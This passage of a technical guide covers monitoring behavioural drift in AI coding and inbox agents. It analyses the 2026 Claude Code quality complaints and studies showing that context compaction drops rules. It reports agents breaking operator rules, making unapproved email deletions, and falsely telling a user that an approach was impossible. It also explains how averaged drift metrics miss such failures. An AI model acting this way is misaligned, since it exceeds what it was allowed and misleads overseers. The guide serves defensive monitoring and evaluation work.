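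An average like this can hide a drastic change. Suppose all 12 measures stand at 0.94, the typical starting value of the index in Rath's simulations. If the stability of tool choice falls to zero, the index drops only to 0.86. If the order in which the agent uses tools also changes completely, the index drops to 0.78, which is still too high to trigger the alarm. Rath calls the rate at which people have to override the agent "the ultimate drift indicator", but its weight is less than 0.07, so it could not trigger the alarm alone from that starting point.

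The paper does not calibrate its cut-off of 0.75 against an unchanged agent, and even the scores of agents left alone in Rath's simulations fall from 0.94 to 0.67 over 200 interactions. The paper also uses 0.85 to define detectable drift and 0.70 to select cases for classification. Requiring three windows in a row adds little if the window moves forward one interaction at a time, because the three windows then share 48 of their 50 interactions and are almost the same measurement.

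An operator who wants a single number for a dashboard can still combine the measures into an index, after setting its cut-off from repeated sessions of their own unchanged agent. Alarms should be based on the separate measures, and the count of dangerous actions should not be included in any average.

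## Finding what caused a shift and whether it matters

An alarm means that an agent's behaviour differs by more than chance would explain. It doesn't identify the cause or show that anyone is worse off. A coding agent that reads fewer files per edit may have become careless, or it may have become better at finding the right file. To find out, the operator can work through these steps:

1. Rule out a change in the work, by replaying old tasks or comparing within task types.
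2. Date the shift as closely as the logs allow.
3. List everything that changed around that date, including the model, settings, prompt, tools, memory, harness and the logging itself.
4. Replay the same tasks on the new version, restoring one item from the list at a time, to see which restoration brings the old behaviour back.
5. Compare outcomes under the old and new behaviour, such as tests passed, work later undone and rules broken.

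For step 2, the operator can compute one measure per day and try every possible dividing date. Over $n$ days, a standard choice is the day $\tau$ that maximises

$$\frac{\tau(n-\tau)}{n}\left(\bar x_{\text{up to }\tau}-\bar x_{\text{after }\tau}\right)^2$$

where the two $\bar x$ terms are the averages up to and after that day. The fraction in front makes it harder for one odd day at either end to win. Over 30 days, it is 7.5 for a split in the middle and about 1 for a split after the first day. Since the search picks the largest of 29 values, an ordinary threshold would be too lenient. If days are roughly independent, a permutation test that repeats the whole search on shuffled days gives a suitable one.

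Even when the exact date of a shift is known, it can have many possible causes. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) lists one release of Claude Code on April 17 and another on April 18. According to caleb.software's *Goodbye Claude, Hello Pi* (2026), there had been 244 releases that year by September 21, and more than three quarters of them, roughly five a week, had changed the system prompt or the tool descriptions.

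### The Claude Code complaints of 2026

In early April 2026, Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD, posted on GitHub an analysis of her team's use of Claude Code. Claude Code stores sessions on the user's computer, so she had months of logs. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) gives the totals as 6,852 session files, 234,760 tool calls and 17,871 blocks of reasoning text.

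Her main measure was the number of files the agent read for each file it edited. gu-log's *17,871 Thinking Blocks Later* (2026) puts it at 6.6 in late January, before a sharp fall by mid-March. *It Got Dumber*, a competitor's marketing page, gives 2.8 for a transition period and 2.0 afterwards. The fall from 6.6 to 2.0 matches the 70% drop in reading before edits reported in Wallstreetcn's *Claude Code "Flops" After Update, Thinking Depth Plummets 67%* (2026). The median length of the reasoning also fell, from about 2,200 characters around the start of February to 720 in late February and 600 after March 12.

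According to TechRadar's *'Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks'*, Laurenzo linked the decline to a setting that hid the reasoning text. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team replied on Hacker News that the setting affected only the display. He added that sessions stored with it on contained no raw reasoning, which had probably influenced the analysis. A change in logging can therefore look like a change in behaviour, but it would not explain the fall in file reads, because those came from the tool calls.

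Cherny instead pointed to two changes. On February 9, with the launch of Claude Opus 4.6, the model began setting its own reasoning length. On March 3, the default reasoning effort dropped from high to medium. But a commenter who claimed to have written the analysis replied that the team already used maximum effort and had switched off the February feature. According to *The Claude Code Nerf* (2026), Cherny later accepted that this feature had left some turns with no reasoning.

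The cause may also have been outside the agent. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* quotes Laurenzo describing her team's work as very consistent, but the code may have become harder to work with. A commenter in Hacker News' *Issue* suggested that the team's dozens of simultaneous agents had produced code too tangled for any agent to maintain. Rerunning January's tasks on January's code would have tested this.

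Other heavy users in the same discussion noticed no decline. Several said they broke their work into small steps or detailed plans, so they may have depended less on the agent's own research. One user set the effort to maximum, switched off the February feature and found that Claude performed as before, but used up the token allowance about 40% faster. This was an attempt at step 4, but the user changed two settings at once and judged quality by impression.

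### Anthropic's explanation

Anthropic's account of April 23 named three changes:

| Change | In effect | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Users found the agent less intelligent |
| Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for an hour | March 26 to April 10 | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd tool choices |
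| Prompt line limiting text to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in final answers | April 16 to April 20 | A 3% drop on one evaluation |

The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first had trouble telling the complaints apart from normal variation in user feedback. An executive quoted by LeadDev noted that about seven weeks passed between the first change and the published explanation.

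InfoQ writes that the symptoms Laurenzo reported align closely with the three causes, but the timing does not match well. The ratio of reads to edits was already low in mid-March, before the bug appeared, and the prompt line went live after she had published. Only the lower effort setting could have contributed to the mid-March figures, but by late February, before that change, the median reasoning length had fallen by 1,480 of the eventual 1,600 characters.

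The timing suggests a cause in February. The baseline for reasoning length ended on February 8, one day before the date Cherny gave for the launch of Opus 4.6. If the team switched to the new model, the comparison may partly be between two models, and the newer one may read less before editing. Anthropic's account doesn't cover this period. The tool counts are good evidence that the agent's behaviour on these projects changed, but the cause of the February decline is still unknown. The counts also come from one team's projects, so they can't show how Claude Code behaved for everyone else.

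### Why Anthropic's tests missed the changes

The bug got past code reviews, automated tests and Anthropic's own daily use of the product. It occurred only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One changed how the program displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. So even changes that seem to affect only the display belong on the list in step 3.

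The prompt line went through several weeks of internal testing without any sign of harm. During the investigation, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt and used a broader set of evaluations to measure the effect of each. One evaluation showed the 3% drop. A drop on one evaluation out of several could be chance, but that is less likely here because the drop appeared with both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

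Detecting a small drop also takes many runs. If 3% means a fall in the pass rate from 70% to 67%, detecting it 80% of the time takes about 3,800 independent runs of each version. Running both versions on the same tasks can reduce that number considerably.

Success rates can also stay level while the work gets worse. An outside tracker that benchmarked Claude Code daily showed nothing unusual when Laurenzo's analysis came out. *The Claude Code Nerf* attributes such gaps to the agent's ability to recover from individual mistakes, so users experience many small losses of quality that a pass rate doesn't record. Step 5 should therefore include the user's corrections and the time to a usable result. One Hacker News commenter found that their swear words per message had doubled, and concluded that either the model had got worse or they had become less patient.

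Whether a shift matters can also depend on what users want. Anthropic's tests showed that medium effort gave slightly worse results with much shorter waits, and the company judged this a good trade. It reversed the decision after users said they preferred to have the better results by default.

### Restoring one component at a time

Restoring components one by one works well if their effects simply add up, but changes can also interact. Anthropic says the prompt line hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes. This invented example shows the average number of files read per edit, after two changes called A and B:

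| Version | Effects add up | Only the combination matters | Either change is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither change | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Only A | 5 | 6 | 2 |
| Only B | 3 | 6 | 2 |
| Both (the current version) | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Undoing A leaves only B in place. In the first column, undoing A raises the figure from 2 to 3 and undoing B raises it to 5, so B is the main cause. In the second, undoing either change completely restores the old behaviour, so each looks like the sole cause. In the third, undoing either change has no effect, so the operator may wrongly conclude that neither is a cause.

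With two suspected changes, it is best to run all four combinations. Five suspected changes allow 32 combinations, but the operator can learn most of what matters from 12: the old version, the new version, the new version with each change undone, and the old version with each change added. After undoing a change, the operator should read the prompt and settings that the harness actually sends. InfoQ mentions a Reddit user who reported that Claude Code's length limits were still in its prompt after the announced reversal.

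In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) used this approach to study compaction. In each test session, the agent received a rule early in the conversation, such as never to email anyone outside the company. It then did long stretches of harmless work before receiving a request that would break the rule. A program checked the agent's final tool call. Across seven models, with 27 sessions each, the agents never broke a rule while the full history was in place. After compaction, they broke the rule in 30% of sessions.

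Chen then varied one thing at a time with the model GLM-5.1. A long history that still contained the rule led to no violations, so length was not the cause. A summary without the rule led to violations in 60% of sessions, and restoring the rule to the same summary reduced the rate to zero.

A further test separated the model that wrote the summary from the model that acted on it. The table gives the share of 15 sessions in which the agent broke the rule:

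| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

In the main experiment, GLM never broke a rule after compaction. This table suggests that its good summaries were the reason, because it broke the rule about half the time when it worked from another model's summary. But DeepSeek's summaries led to violations in 93% of sessions when DeepSeek acted on them and 33% when Claude did, so Chen's conclusion that the failures depend on the summariser and not on the agent is too strong.

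### Small average shifts and serious faults

Averages can miss this kind of failure almost entirely. Ding and colleagues found practically no average change in a model's manner after compaction, but in Wang and colleagues' inbox experiment, the agent made unapproved deletions after compaction in 30 of 100 sessions. Each tool's share of calls might not have revealed the deletions either, because rare calls barely affect it.

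An average over many rules can also mislead. In Chen's study, violations rose by 50 points for five rules specific to an organisation, such as a $100 spending limit, but by only 6 points for four general safety rules, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Models usually refuse requests to break general safety rules, so an operator who tested only those requests would have missed the 50-point rise.

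The inbox figure is less precise than "30 of 100 sessions" suggests, because the sessions came from 20 random seeds, each combined with five ways of telling the agent to continue. If sessions with the same seed had a correlation of 0.5, the 100 sessions would be as informative as 33 independent ones. The 95% interval would then be roughly 14% to 46% instead of 21% to 39%, still far from zero.

Wang and colleagues also had the user repeat the rule in the first message after compaction, and sessions with deletions fell from 30 to 13. Losing the rule was therefore probably not the only cause of the deletions. In the session that the paper illustrates, the summary also misdescribed the job as deleting promotional and spam emails, when the user had asked only for suggestions, and repeating the rule doesn't correct that error.

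### A decision lost in compaction

Compaction can also lose the agent's own decisions. *Wait...what was I doing?* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) describes a session in which an agent running Qwen3.8-27B was looking for a way to copy clean text from a terminal. The agent worked out that it could intercept the program's copy function and decided to do so, but compaction happened before it had written any code. Afterwards, it built a workaround and wrongly told the user that the copy function could not be intercepted.

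The researchers saved the session just before the compaction and restarted it many times, changing only the compaction method. Three AI judges read the resulting code without knowing which method each run had used, and they agreed on every run.

| Method | Runs that followed the original decision |
|---|---|
| No compaction | 15 of 15 |
| TC, which keeps all user messages and all the agent's visible text | 24 of 35 |
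| The default, a summary written by the model | 13 of 35 |
| pi-vcc, which keeps mainly the most recent part | 12 of 35 |

The runs without compaction matter because an agent can change its mind for other reasons, but in these runs it never did. They needed a slightly different model configuration to fit the longer history, but TC did about as well in that configuration (7 of 10) as in the original.

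The agent had stated its decision only in its reasoning, which the default summariser doesn't receive. TC could look that reasoning up, so Woolford and Suzuki removed this ability and ran TC another 70 times. The agent still followed the decision in 40 runs, compared with 25 of 70 for the other two methods combined. The agent's visible messages and actions probably contained enough clues to reconstruct the plan. With GPT-6.1 Terra, this reduced version of TC preserved the decision in 14 of 20 runs and the default in none. Every default summary had described the session as a finished investigation that had found no way to intercept the function.

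Woolford and Suzuki developed TC themselves. All the runs start from a single session, which they chose because an agent using pi-vcc had lost its decision there. This probably makes pi-vcc look worse than it usually is, but it doesn't bias the results for the default method in the same way. They registered their hypotheses and scoring definition before collecting the results.

A different solution is not necessarily worse, and a separate command for copying clean text, for example, would have been a reasonable design. But in most runs where the agent abandoned the original plan, it did so because it falsely believed the plan was impossible. A probe about the agent's goal would probably have missed this, since the goal had not changed. A better probe would ask a copy of the agent, before and after compaction, which approach it has chosen and which it has ruled out.

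### Testing rules directly

If a rule must hold, the operator needs to test it directly, regardless of the similarity scores. The first check is whether the rule is still in the text the agent reads. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) tested agents in four fields where violations were common. Agents broke no rules when given their full history or a compacted version that kept the rules, but broke them in 87% of cases when the compacted version left the rules out.

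Compaction often loses rules. Wang and colleagues inserted rules into long histories, and the compaction methods they tested kept only 17% of them on average. When they used 126 rules that people had written in real GitHub issues, no method kept more than 28.6%. More rules survived in shorter histories, including about 90% in one set of 10,000-token histories.

A program can do part of this check by searching for a rule's key words. In *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory* (2026), such a test agreed closely with two human annotators. Chen's simpler keyword check agreed with an AI judge only 83% of the time, so a person or a second judge should read the doubtful cases.

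The second check is whether the agent obeys the rule, and for this the operator needs to know what it would do without one. Wang and colleagues measure the effect of a rule after compaction as

$$\mathrm{ER}=\frac{c_{\text{compacted}}-c_{\text{no rule}}}{c_{\text{restated}}-c_{\text{no rule}}}$$

Each $c$ is the share of test questions on which the model made the choice the rule requires. The first is for a history that contained the rule before compaction, the second for a full history that never contained it, and the third for a compacted history with the rule added at the end. If these shares are 60%, 50% and 95%, then ER is 10/45, or 0.22. The agent complies most of the time, but less than a quarter of the rule's effect has survived.

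One simple fix is to store the rules separately and put them back after every compaction. In Chen's main tests, this took about 47 tokens and reduced violations to zero. A similar method by Wang and colleagues kept more than 90% of the rules, and models then followed them on at least 93% of test questions. Placing a rule in the system prompt also worked in Chen's tests, because the harness did not compact the system prompt. Violations rose by 50 points when the same rule was in a user message and by 45 when it was in memory.

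After each compaction, the operator of the inbox agent can directly test a copy of the agent with simulated tools. The operator first searches the new history for the instruction to wait, then tells the copy to continue, using several wordings that don't authorise a deletion. A single deletion should raise an alarm, even if the energy distance and the tool shares are well within their usual range.
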